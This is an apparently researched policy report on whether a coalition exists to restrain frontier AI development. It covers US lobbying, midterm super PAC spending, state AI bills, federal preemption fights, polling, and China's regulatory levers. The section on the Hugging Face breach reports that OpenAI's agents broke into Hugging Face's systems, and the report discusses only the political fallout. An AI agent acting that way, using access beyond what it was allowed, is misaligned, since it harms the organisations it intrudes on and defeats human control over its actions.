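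Anthropic would support testing, audits and equal limits on pace under either reading, so that support does little to settle the matter. Its position on rules that would hurt it more than its rivals would be better evidence. For example, a ceiling at today's level of capability would stop Anthropic and let Meta catch up. Amodei's rejection of a pause fits the self-serving reading, but he also gives a reason unrelated to profit, that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi wants him to say whether he would accept an indefinite pause that covered everyone. A clear answer would show how much of his objection concerns China.

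The amendments companies request in private would also be good evidence, as would their behavior after losing the lead and the access they actually give outside evaluators. In thezvi's view, companies have given less access than they promised because they want to protect their intellectual property. Based on the record so far, Anthropic seems to believe what it says about the danger, but most of the remedies it proposes would leave it in the lead.

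OpenAI's record is more contradictory. While the company endorsed pacing, its president, Greg Brockman, was among the largest donors to a political network that campaigns for light regulation. His donations were personal, so they don't prove that OpenAI's statements were insincere, but they meant that legislators heard different messages from the company's leadership.

### Lobbying, expertise and the race with China

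Direct access to the president has worked better for the industry than formal lobbying. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. By contrast, Huang's months of personal lobbying won Nvidia its Chinese sales. Huang resigned in November over a security scandal involving a former executive of a major customer. Trump and Vice President Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to take him back, and the directors did so 11 days after he left. Nvidia has since looked for lobbyists with Democratic connections.

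Companies also supply much of the information that officials use. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a CCIA estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, but legislators who lack the staff to make their own may have little else to rely on.

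Supporters of regulation have the same advantage. Anthropic published a legislative proposal with Amodei's June essay, so a congressional office could start from that draft instead of writing its own. thezvi, who supports requiring risk reports, doubts anyone knows how to specify a report that companies could not game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept a separate policy for its own use.

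The race with China has probably been the industry's most effective argument in Washington. Its conclusion is that a country must give up safety rules to win, a belief Abiri (2025) calls the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Google told the government in 2025 that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global AI competition. Vance made a similar case in Paris that year, warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

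Abiri argues that this reasoning depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a technical lead lasts, that regulation slows companies substantially, and that the speed gained is worth more to national security than the safety lost. Against the first, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a country gains little lasting advantage from removing its safeguards.

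But a small gap is also an argument against delay, because a country that is only months ahead could lose its lead through even a short pause. Amodei assumes a larger lead when he says that the United States can slow down without losing its position. He also wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to keep China behind, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Abiri's figures predate the models of 2026, and a benchmark gap is a rough measure of military or economic advantage.

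Companies on every side use the argument about competition with China selectively. Nvidia sells chips to both American and Chinese customers when Washington allows it, while Anthropic cites China both to justify chip controls and to reject a pause. Alberto reports that Trump responded to Amodei's essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins".

### Money in the midterms

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, used a very large fund to attack candidates who favored regulation and support friendly ones in both parties. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, follows this model for AI companies.

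The super PAC Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). It has a separate arm for each party. It also has a nonprofit that can pay for advertisements about issues without naming its donors (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

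Its rival, Public First, supports stricter rules. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The condition may have made little difference, since a gift for one purpose can free up other money for campaigns.

NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterms and that 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won. Public First, by its own count, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future had the higher success rate, 85% against 59%, but it supported many candidates in safe seats. A network that backed 40 candidates who each had a 97% chance of winning and 8 who had even odds could expect about 43 victories without changing any result.

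Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending before the final week went to contested general-election races. The networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including more than $21 million on the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million there to oppose Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him.

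Bores lost, which is the best evidence that Leading the Future's money could hurt a candidate, because its side won despite spending much less. But it is impossible to know whether the advertisements decided the race. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the defeat of a prominent advocate of regulation did not give the industry an opponent of regulation in his place. The main benefit to the industry may have been the warning to other legislators.

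The victory also lost the network some support. After OpenAI employees objected, Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

In the general election, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) treats results like this as a rejection of Silicon Valley's donors. But Democrats gained across the country that night, so Graham's defeat is weak evidence about AI money in particular. In the close races, most Republicans backed by either network lost,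 including those backed by Public First.

Winning candidates do not always support the policies their backers want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. Public First spent money on several candidates with a record on AI regulation, including Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws before winning seats in the House.

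Still, Leading the Future doesn't need a majority in Congress, because it largely aims to stop or weaken bills, which is easier than passing them. A few sympathetic members in the right positions may be enough. Its spokesman noted after the election that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

### Results in the states

The laws themselves are a better measure of the industry's success than the elections.

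| Bill | Main provisions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety plans, the ability to shut a model down, liability for serious harm | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Law in 2025 |
| California SB 813 | Private certification, with some protection from lawsuits | Did not pass in 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports | Law in 2025, in a weakened form |
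| Illinois SB 315 | Transparency about safety | Passed in 2026 |
| Utah HB 286 | Safety and child protection plans, incident reports | Died in the state Senate in 2026 |

The veto of California's SB 1047 was the industry's clearest victory. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic first asked for amendments, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how people would use them. A year later he signed SB 53, also by State Senator Scott Wiener, which mainly requires large developers to disclose their safety practices.

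New York followed a similar path. The legislature's version of the RAISE Act would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and made the law similar to SB 53. Amodei says that Anthropic helped pass SB 53, RAISE and Illinois' SB 315, all of which he describes as transparency laws. He has since argued that transparency is no longer enough.

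SB 813 would have let private bodies certify a developer's safety practices and given certified developers a defense in some lawsuits. Amodei's June proposal would also allow private evaluators, subject to government inspection, but he opposes giving developers protection from liability in return. Such protection could let a company use a weak certificate to avoid a well-founded lawsuit.

In Utah, the White House opposed a state AI bill, HB 286. It wrote to the state Senate's majority leader in February 2026 that HB 286 was "an unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it then died in the Senate. Four months later, its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, won almost 70% of the vote in a primary against a sitting state senator. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

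Opponents of restraint have had more success weakening state laws than preventing them. None of the new laws in California, New York or Illinois limits how much a company may train or requires approval before a release. Some of this caution came from legislators and Anthropic, which argued for years that it was too early for stricter rules.

### The fight over preemption

Many companies prefer one weak national law to a growing number of state laws. In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The industry had far more money than its opponents, but it lost partly because state officials of both parties wanted to keep their own powers.

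Trump then tried to get much of the same result without Congress. His order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to form a team to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal regulation overrides conflicting laws such as Colorado's. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this.

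The suits by xAI and the Justice Department may have pushed Colorado to replace its 2024 AI law in May, before any judge had ruled on them. The new version relies mainly on notices, and Butler's group says it drops important safety and testing requirements. But Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations about the original law when he signed it, so the lawsuits were not the only reason for the change.

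Supporters of preemption in Congress have had to offer more in exchange with each attempt. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft cut the proposed freeze from ten years to three, but 203 state lawmakers from 42 states still opposed it. The pair's narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding obligations for AI developers in only three areas (risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting), and it covers only developers that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

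On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would turn the bill's preemption clause into a floor, so that states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. Amodei also wants a floor. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of the month, and Trahan may proceed without him. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said at a debate that preemption was not really an objective for its own sake and that the question was whether the country had a harmonized approach. A floor would not create a harmonized approach, because companies would still have to follow the strictest state's law.

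Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January, so a federal bill will need at least four Republican votes to reach 60, and then Trump's signature. If it fails, the state laws will remain in force, which is a poor result for companies that wanted a single light regulatory standard, though they would still face no federal limit on what they may train.

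## Who outside the industry favors or opposes restraint?

A federal limit on frontier AI would need votes from both parties, but most people pressing legislators to act on AI want something other than a limit on training. Some want rules on particular uses, such as chatbots for children or software that replaces workers. Others worry about electricity prices, and many want to keep data centers out of their towns. A law could satisfy any one of these demands without slowing frontier development.

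### What each group wants

Unions mostly want a say in how employers use AI. The Writers Guild of America, which represents Hollywood screenwriters, went on strike in 2023 partly over AI and won contract terms that limit how studios use it. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, have pressed California to require a human driver in heavy autonomous trucks. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic campaign adviser, said younger union members in Michigan fear that AI will eliminate the careers they are just starting (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). He suggested retraining and perhaps rules on AI-related layoffs, but admitted that nobody had a robust answer yet.

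Other workers gain from the boom, including construction union members who get jobs building data centers and steelworkers who can supply the materials. The Alliance for American Manufacturing (2026), a partnership between manufacturers and the steelworkers' union, surveyed 1,800 registered voters in December 2025. It found that 69% were concerned about AI's effect on manufacturing jobs and 73% thought data center projects should use American-made materials to maximize job growth. Voters could hold both views and still want the data centers built.

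Residents who oppose data centers form the largest movement and have won the most victories. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, described in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 65% opposed building data centers in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. A company could address most of the other objections without training a smaller model, by using less water, paying for its own power supply and building farther from houses.

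Local opposition can still slow frontier development, because developers need sites for data centers. According to a monitoring group cited by Fortune (2025), local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of data center investment in the second quarter of 2025. But a company can often build elsewhere. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* cites Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia as a sign of where rejected investment might go.

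Parents' groups and many religious conservatives focus on children. Several families have sued AI companies after teenagers died by suicide following long exchanges with chatbots. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed banning AI companions for minors. They also sponsored the 2025 bill on mandatory Department of Energy testing, so legislators who start with child safety sometimes move on to regulating frontier development. Some conservatives go much further. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck joined prominent AI scientists in signing an October 2025 statement that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

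These groups have limited influence as voting blocs. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) reports that white evangelicals voted Republican by 82% to 16%, so Republican leaders have little reason to fear losing them over AI. Parents of children under 18 favored Democrats by 53% to 44%, nearly the same split as other voters.

Safety researchers and campaigners are the only group whose main demand is a limit on frontier development. They are few, and they disagree about whether to seek a ban, a pause or mandatory tests. Some have begun to describe the danger in economic terms. Brendan Steinhauser, who managed a Republican senator's 2014 campaign and now leads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin (*Voters fiercely reject data centers*) that data centers represent voters' fear of losing their jobs and of rising energy prices. This argument wins safety campaigners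 a larger audience, but legislators who accept it might respond with help on power bills rather than limits on frontier development.

Employees of AI companies have more influence within their companies than in politics. After staff protested in 2018, Google did not renew a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and OpenAI's employees helped stop Greg Brockman's second donation to Leading the Future. More than 100 current and former employees of leading developers asked Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047 in 2024, but he vetoed it.

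Employees do not always use their power to support oversight. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. Many of them had been expecting to sell shares soon at a high valuation. Signing the July 2026 letter on pacing AI research did not require giving up anything comparable.

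China hawks, who put competition with Beijing first, want limits on Chinese AI. They often agree with safety campaigners about chip exports, but not about anything that would slow American companies. They could in theory accept a pause that also stopped China, but they are the least likely to believe Beijing would keep to one.

Business users mainly want reliable access to the models they already use, so they would fight another order like the one on Fable 5. A cap on future training would hurt them less at first. Some might welcome mandatory testing, since they are liable for mistakes they make with a supplier's product.

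Pension savers own shares in AI companies through index funds, often without having chosen them. A cap that lowered share prices would hurt them whether or not they use chatbots. They have not organized around the issue, but ABC News figures show that people aged 65 and over cast 35% of the votes in November. Older voters are also less worried about work, according to *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026), a survey of 3,000 midterm voters by the polling project Navigator. Only 27% of those over 65 put jobs and the economy among their top five issues, compared with 47% of younger voters.

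Leaders of regions hoping for investment oppose limits on construction, though their residents may disagree. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* reports that Michigan Governor Gretchen Whitmer supported data centers while more than a dozen of the state's municipalities and counties passed moratoria. When Monterey Park, California, banned data centers in June 2026, an industry group told Governing that the vote signaled "the area is closed for business". Nobody had formally campaigned against the ban, and the developer had already withdrawn.

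| Group | Main demand | What a cap on training would do for it |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | Control over automation at work | Slow future job losses, but not those from existing models |
| Residents near data centers | No construction nearby, lower bills | Reduce demand for new sites |
| Parents and religious conservatives | Safe products for children | Very little |
| Safety campaigners | Limits on frontier development | Meet the demand directly |
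| AI company employees | Safer development, mostly | Reduce the risk, and perhaps the value of their shares |
| China hawks | An American lead | Threaten the lead unless China is bound too |
| Business users | Reliable, affordable tools | Delay better ones |
| Pension savers | Rising share prices | Probably lower them |
| Regions seeking investment | Construction and tax revenue | Reduce both |

### What voters say about AI

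Americans have wanted more regulation of AI for some time. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* asked 1,330 people whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Sixty-five percent chose too little, including 77% of Democrats, 53% of Republicans and 43% of people who felt very positive about AI. But the question did not specify a kind of regulation, so people who wanted warning labels on chatbots would have given the same answer as people who wanted a ban on superintelligence.

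AI nevertheless ranks near the bottom when people compare it with other issues. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters chose AI as their top issue from a list of 16, against 29% for the cost of living. The Cato Institute, which opposes heavy regulation, cites an October poll by the *New York Times* and Siena in which less than 1% considered AI and data centers the most important issue in their vote for Congress.

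The NBC exit poll of November 2026 seems to contradict this. According to NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Nazzaro and Frazin report that 23% called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives the same total, 56%, but for AI and data centers combined.

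| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb.–Mar. 2026, 1,330 people | Has government done too little, too much or the right amount to regulate AI? | 65% too little |
| Puck | June 2026, voters | Most important of 16 issues | AI: 1% first choice, 4% first or second |
| The Conversation | Aug. 2026, 1,000 adults | Construction of data centers in your community | 65% opposed |
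| NBC exit poll | Nov. 2026, voters in 45 states | Importance of AI and data centers in vote for Congress | 56% crucial or major |
| NBC exit poll | Same | Will AI do society more harm or more good? | About two-thirds more harm |
| Navigator | Nov. 2026, 3,000 midterm voters | Top five issues in vote for Congress | Cost of living 60%; AI not among the leaders |

Most of the apparent contradiction comes from how the questions were asked. Voters can call any number of issues major factors, but they have to choose when ranking them. Asking about data centers may also remind people of an issue they would not have raised themselves. But rankings can understate concern. Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* reports that the NBC exit poll offered only six answers to its question about the country's most important issue. AI was not one of them. People who chose the economy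 may have been thinking of their power bills or of losing their jobs to AI.

### Did AI decide the election?

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, and opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Mills reports. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped build them. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in how these areas voted.

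The local results are weaker evidence about the country as a whole than the score suggests. Ohio had 21 of the 41 contests, and campaigners usually get a measure onto the ballot where opposition is already strong. The measures also ranged from outright bans to zoning rules and advisory votes.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "AI boosters". This would be stronger evidence that supporting AI hurt them if most of the Republicans who won had been skeptics. But congressional Republicans leaned toward supporting data centers on average, so many of those who lost would be boosters whatever the reason for their defeat.

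The survey described in The Conversation offers better evidence. Opponents of data centers preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%, and opposition was still linked to voting intention after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. However, they questioned people only once, so they cannot show whether the opposition or the voting preference came first. Some voters may have turned against data centers because Democratic candidates they already liked were campaigning against them.

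Republican voters fit the claim that AI decided the election least well. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, most of them opposed a new data center in their area and still voted Republican. Becoming more skeptical of data centers did not reliably save a candidate. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas lost after saying his state would stop issuing new data center permits, while Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who had also become more skeptical, won.

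In a post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, which Mills describes, 1% of voters said AI had driven their vote. If all of them voted Democratic and would otherwise have voted Republican, AI added roughly 2 points to the national Democratic lead. ABC News' figures imply that the lead was about 10 points, so those votes would not have changed the overall outcome. However, 2 points can change the result in a close seat, and an issue can also matter without being anyone's main reason for voting.

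Voters' own explanations suggest that the elections were more a referendum on Trump than on AI, though an investment analyst quoted by The Free Press Journal thought the opposite. Adevărul reports that 44% said opposing Trump was one reason for their House vote. In the Navigator survey, inflation and the cost of living were far ahead of every other issue. Data centers probably helped Democrats most where candidates connected them to electricity bills, which makes AI part of a campaign about prices. The winners therefore have a much stronger mandate to deal with those bills than to limit AI training.

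### The effect of the Hugging Face breach

Safety researchers had warned about incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which became public in July 2026. If such incidents build coalitions for restraint, the effects of this one should be visible in both opinion and legislation.

They are hard to find in public opinion. Much of the hostility came first. In a March NBC News poll, reported in The Greek Courier (2026), 46% of voters had negative views of AI and 26% had positive ones. The next month, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved limits on future data centers by roughly two to one (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). Opposition to data centers in Annenberg's polls rose from 49% early in the year to 61% in the summer, according to PBS News, but local disputes and campaign advertising could explain the rise.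 The March figure also can't be compared with the two-thirds in the exit poll, because the questions differed.

The share of voters who consider AI their most important issue is a closer test. It was 1% in June, before the breach, and less than 1% in October, although the pollsters again used different questions. No poll has isolated the breach's effect, but if the breach had changed many people's priorities, some sign should have appeared by October.

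The breach had a clearer effect on people close to the industry. The July letter came soon afterward, and Amodei cited the attack in his September essay. The bill to ban superintelligence, which reached Congress that month, went further than the earlier bills on testing and data centers. But Sanders had wanted a moratorium since March. Sixteen days after the election, Lori Trahan offered to let states keep stronger laws, and the election may have influenced her more than the breach did. Congress had enacted none of these bills by the end of November.

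The history of drug regulation in the United States suggests that an incident can produce a law when a bill is already before Congress. Senator Estes Kefauver spent several years investigating the drug industry, mainly over high prices, but his bill had stalled by 1962. Then Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, had caused severe birth defects. Congress passed a version of the bill that year, which required companies to prove their drugs effective before selling them but left out Kefauver's main proposals on prices.

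Thalidomide's victims were easy for anyone to recognize, and Kefauver had a bill ready. The Hugging Face breach affected a company that most voters had probably never heard of. Legislators now have more bills ready than they did in July, so a later incident that hurt ordinary people could have a much larger effect. Kefauver's experience suggests that a campaign about prices can lead to safety rules, but only after something shifts attention to safety.

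### Is there a durable coalition for restraint?

The best argument that a coalition for restraint exists starts with public opinion. Majorities in both parties wanted more regulation before the election season began, and opposition to data centers also crosses party lines. Power bills, construction noise and layoffs remind people of AI regularly, unlike a distant security incident. Local campaigns also leave behind organizers, mailing lists and officials who owe them something. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

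Legislators have noticed as well. In April, only 6% of senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues. After November, Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of voters on this issue than of the industry's money. The super PACs' reluctance to spend in contested general-election races suggests some of the industry's strategists agreed.

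Local anger at data centers could also restrain frontier AI, even if residents don't intend it to, by leading states to impose moratoria. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the US data center capacity due to open by 2030, according to an estimate in The Free Press Journal, and its incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium. Enough state moratoria would eventually leave developers short of computing power.

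However, these groups agree more on which companies they dislike than on what to do. Legislators could satisfy them separately. Data center developers could pay for their own electricity, Congress could pass rules on chatbots for children, and displaced workers could get retraining. Each concession would leave safety campaigners with fewer allies. The Democratic majority is also an unreliable source of support. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes its voters as united against Trump but divided over the issues that matter most. A coalition of outsiders can also block a data center more easily than it can maintain a national licensing system, which needs technical staff and steady funding for years.

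Growing dependence on AI could weaken the coalition further. Businesses that reorganize their work around a model may oppose rules that might interrupt that work, and new data centers bring towns tax revenue they would miss. Americans' experience with social media is discouraging for advocates of restraint, because people have distrusted the large platforms for years but kept using them, and Congress has passed few laws to restrict them.

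But people can depend on today's models without wanting stronger ones. Brent Buchanan, Cygnal's founder, told some of his focus groups that data centers supported services such as GPS navigation and Netflix. Participants replied that those services already worked, so they saw no need for more data centers. The same reasoning would apply to a cap on training, which would leave existing models in use. That argument would appeal less to business users counting on the next model to be cheaper or more reliable, and to savers whose funds have already paid for the expected growth.

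The evidence points more to a coalition for testing, disclosure and tighter control of data centers than to one for a cap or a pause. People who want safe chatbots, lower bills and protection from layoffs can all accept more oversight of AI companies because they would give up little. Under a cap, some of them would risk jobs, local investment or savings for a safety benefit they have not ranked among their top concerns. Incoming House members such as Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel will find votes for audits more easily than for a limit on training.

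## Can Beijing restrain its AI companies more easily?

Chinese officials have more ways to put pressure on an AI company than American officials do, and they do not have to win an election or find 60 votes in a senate to limit it. The Cairo Review uses the term "state steering" for the way the party-state (the Communist Party and the government it runs) directs private companies without owning them. But most of the formal tools apply to products offered to the public, and few apply to training, which a cap or a pause would have to control.

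### Steering without ownership

Beijing's main formal tool for restraining AI companies is mandatory filing. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, says that since March 2022 companies have had to file any recommendation algorithm that could sway public opinion or mobilize people, and to assess its security. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, extended this system to chatbots in 2023. In practice filing works much like licensing, because a company cannot open a chatbot to the public until officials have accepted its filing.

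The 2023 rules leave a large gap. Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A laboratory could therefore train the country's largest model and use it internally without filing anything under these rules. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) notes that the final version is also milder than the CAC's first proposal, because it dropped fines and orders to terminate a service. Officials can still suspend a service if a company commits a serious violation or refuses to correct a fault.

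Other rules cover data, cybersecurity and research ethics. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, requires AI ethics standards, risk monitoring and safety assessments, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026). In a cybersecurity review, officials examine whether a company's handling of data threatens national security, and they can stop it from signing up new users during the review. In March 2026 regulators told organizations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees. Some high-risk work affecting people's behavior, emotions or health also needs an expert review, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Because this review applies to AI activities in general, it might cover a model before its release, but it concerns harm to people rather than the model's capabilities.

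The state can also steer companies through money and computing power. State-owned enterprises are building large computing platforms, and the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) provides for government purchases of computing services and national monitoring of computing capacity. A company that depends on this capacity has good reason to follow official priorities. Officials can also withhold chips, as in September 2025, when the CAC reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The order was apparently meant to help Chinese chip makers, but it is the closest thing on record to a Chinese limit on training inputs.

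The party's channels of influence are harder to observe. Large private companies have party committees, and in 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary, which gave the investor one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The leadership uses national plans to tell companies and local officials what it wants, and a company that follows the plans can expect contracts and easier approvals.

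*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* lists four targets of China's specific AI rules: generative services, labels on generated content, human-like interaction, and agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). The list does not include training frontier models.

### The campaign against the platforms

The best evidence that Beijing can make companies accept heavy losses predates the current AI boom. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticized China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ten days later the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. The listing would have raised about $34 billion. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for pressing merchants to sell only on its platform.

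The ride-hailing company Didi went public in New York that June. Within days the CAC opened a cybersecurity review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange a year later and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion. The government also banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which destroyed most of that industry. Over the whole campaign, Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

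None of these companies fought the government in court for months, as Anthropic has in the United States. But the campaign hurt the government too, because it made investors wary of Chinese technology companies just as the economy was slowing. In April 2022 the party's Politburo promised to support the platforms' healthy development. Didi's app returned to app stores in January 2023, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs.

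The campaign is an imperfect guide to frontier AI. Officials worried about monopoly, financial risk, data and the political standing of very rich men, and they targeted business practices rather than research. Alibaba kept developing large AI models, such as M6, during the campaign.

### The July 2026 rules on human-like AI

The second case concerns AI directly. On April 10, 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for services that imitate a human personality to provide "sustained emotional interaction". The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* reports that providers may not encourage unhealthy emotional dependence, generate content that triggers extreme emotions in minors, or train models on sensitive conversations with users.

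ByteDance and Alibaba reacted before the rules took effect on July 15. ByteDance's Doubao has more than 300 million monthly users, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. ByteDance told them that Doubao's customizable agents would go offline on July 15. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) says these agents include tutors, role-playing characters and companions with a fixed personality. Alibaba scheduled the shutdown of Qwen's human-like agents for July 10 and of its wider agent functions for July 15. Tencent had already made a similar change to Yuanbao in June.

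Less than a year earlier, the State Council's 2025 opinions on the AI Plus plan had called for faster development of companion-type applications (quoted in 董 and 汪 2026). Officials were thus willing to curb a product that their own growth plan had encouraged.

It is unclear how much this cost the companies. Doubao directed users to a separate companion app, so ByteDance may have kept some of the business. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes an industry observer who thought the companies also wanted to spend less on products with limited commercial prospects. The rules exempt customer service, workplace assistants and education tools that avoid sustained emotional interaction, and these products are probably worth more to the companies.

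The regulator had also narrowed the rules since its first draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), which covered all emotional interaction, whether or not it was sustained. As in 2023, the text was milder after public consultation. Companies may have influenced the change, but their submissions are not public.

### What Beijing could lose

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington can, but that orders cannot make a laboratory good at research. Chinese developers depend on engineers who could work elsewhere, on open research networks and on commercial customers. If the state took over a laboratory, its best people might leave and the rest might spend their time reporting to officials. The Cairo Review therefore predicts that even in a crisis Beijing would first try tighter licensing, control over computing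 power and direct instructions.

Beijing's growth policy also makes restraint harder. The AI Plus plan aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A pause on training would delay the better agents that the plan depends on.

Provinces and cities have their own reasons to resist. Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou subsidize computing power for AI companies, and local officials' careers depend partly on economic growth. ChinaTechNews' *How China Is Building an 'Intelligent Internet,' Writing Global AI Rules* (2026) reports that provinces are deepening manufacturing partnerships with large technology firms. A city that has paid to attract a laboratory has little reason to enforce a pause strictly, especially if it suspects other cities won't.

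The export controls that the Commerce Ministry proposed on October 16, 2026, show how officials try to gain control without losing these benefits. The draft covers 23 AI technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a developer would need a license to export a frontier model's weights or core technology if the model used at least 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or ranked in the global top ten on measures such as performance or usage.

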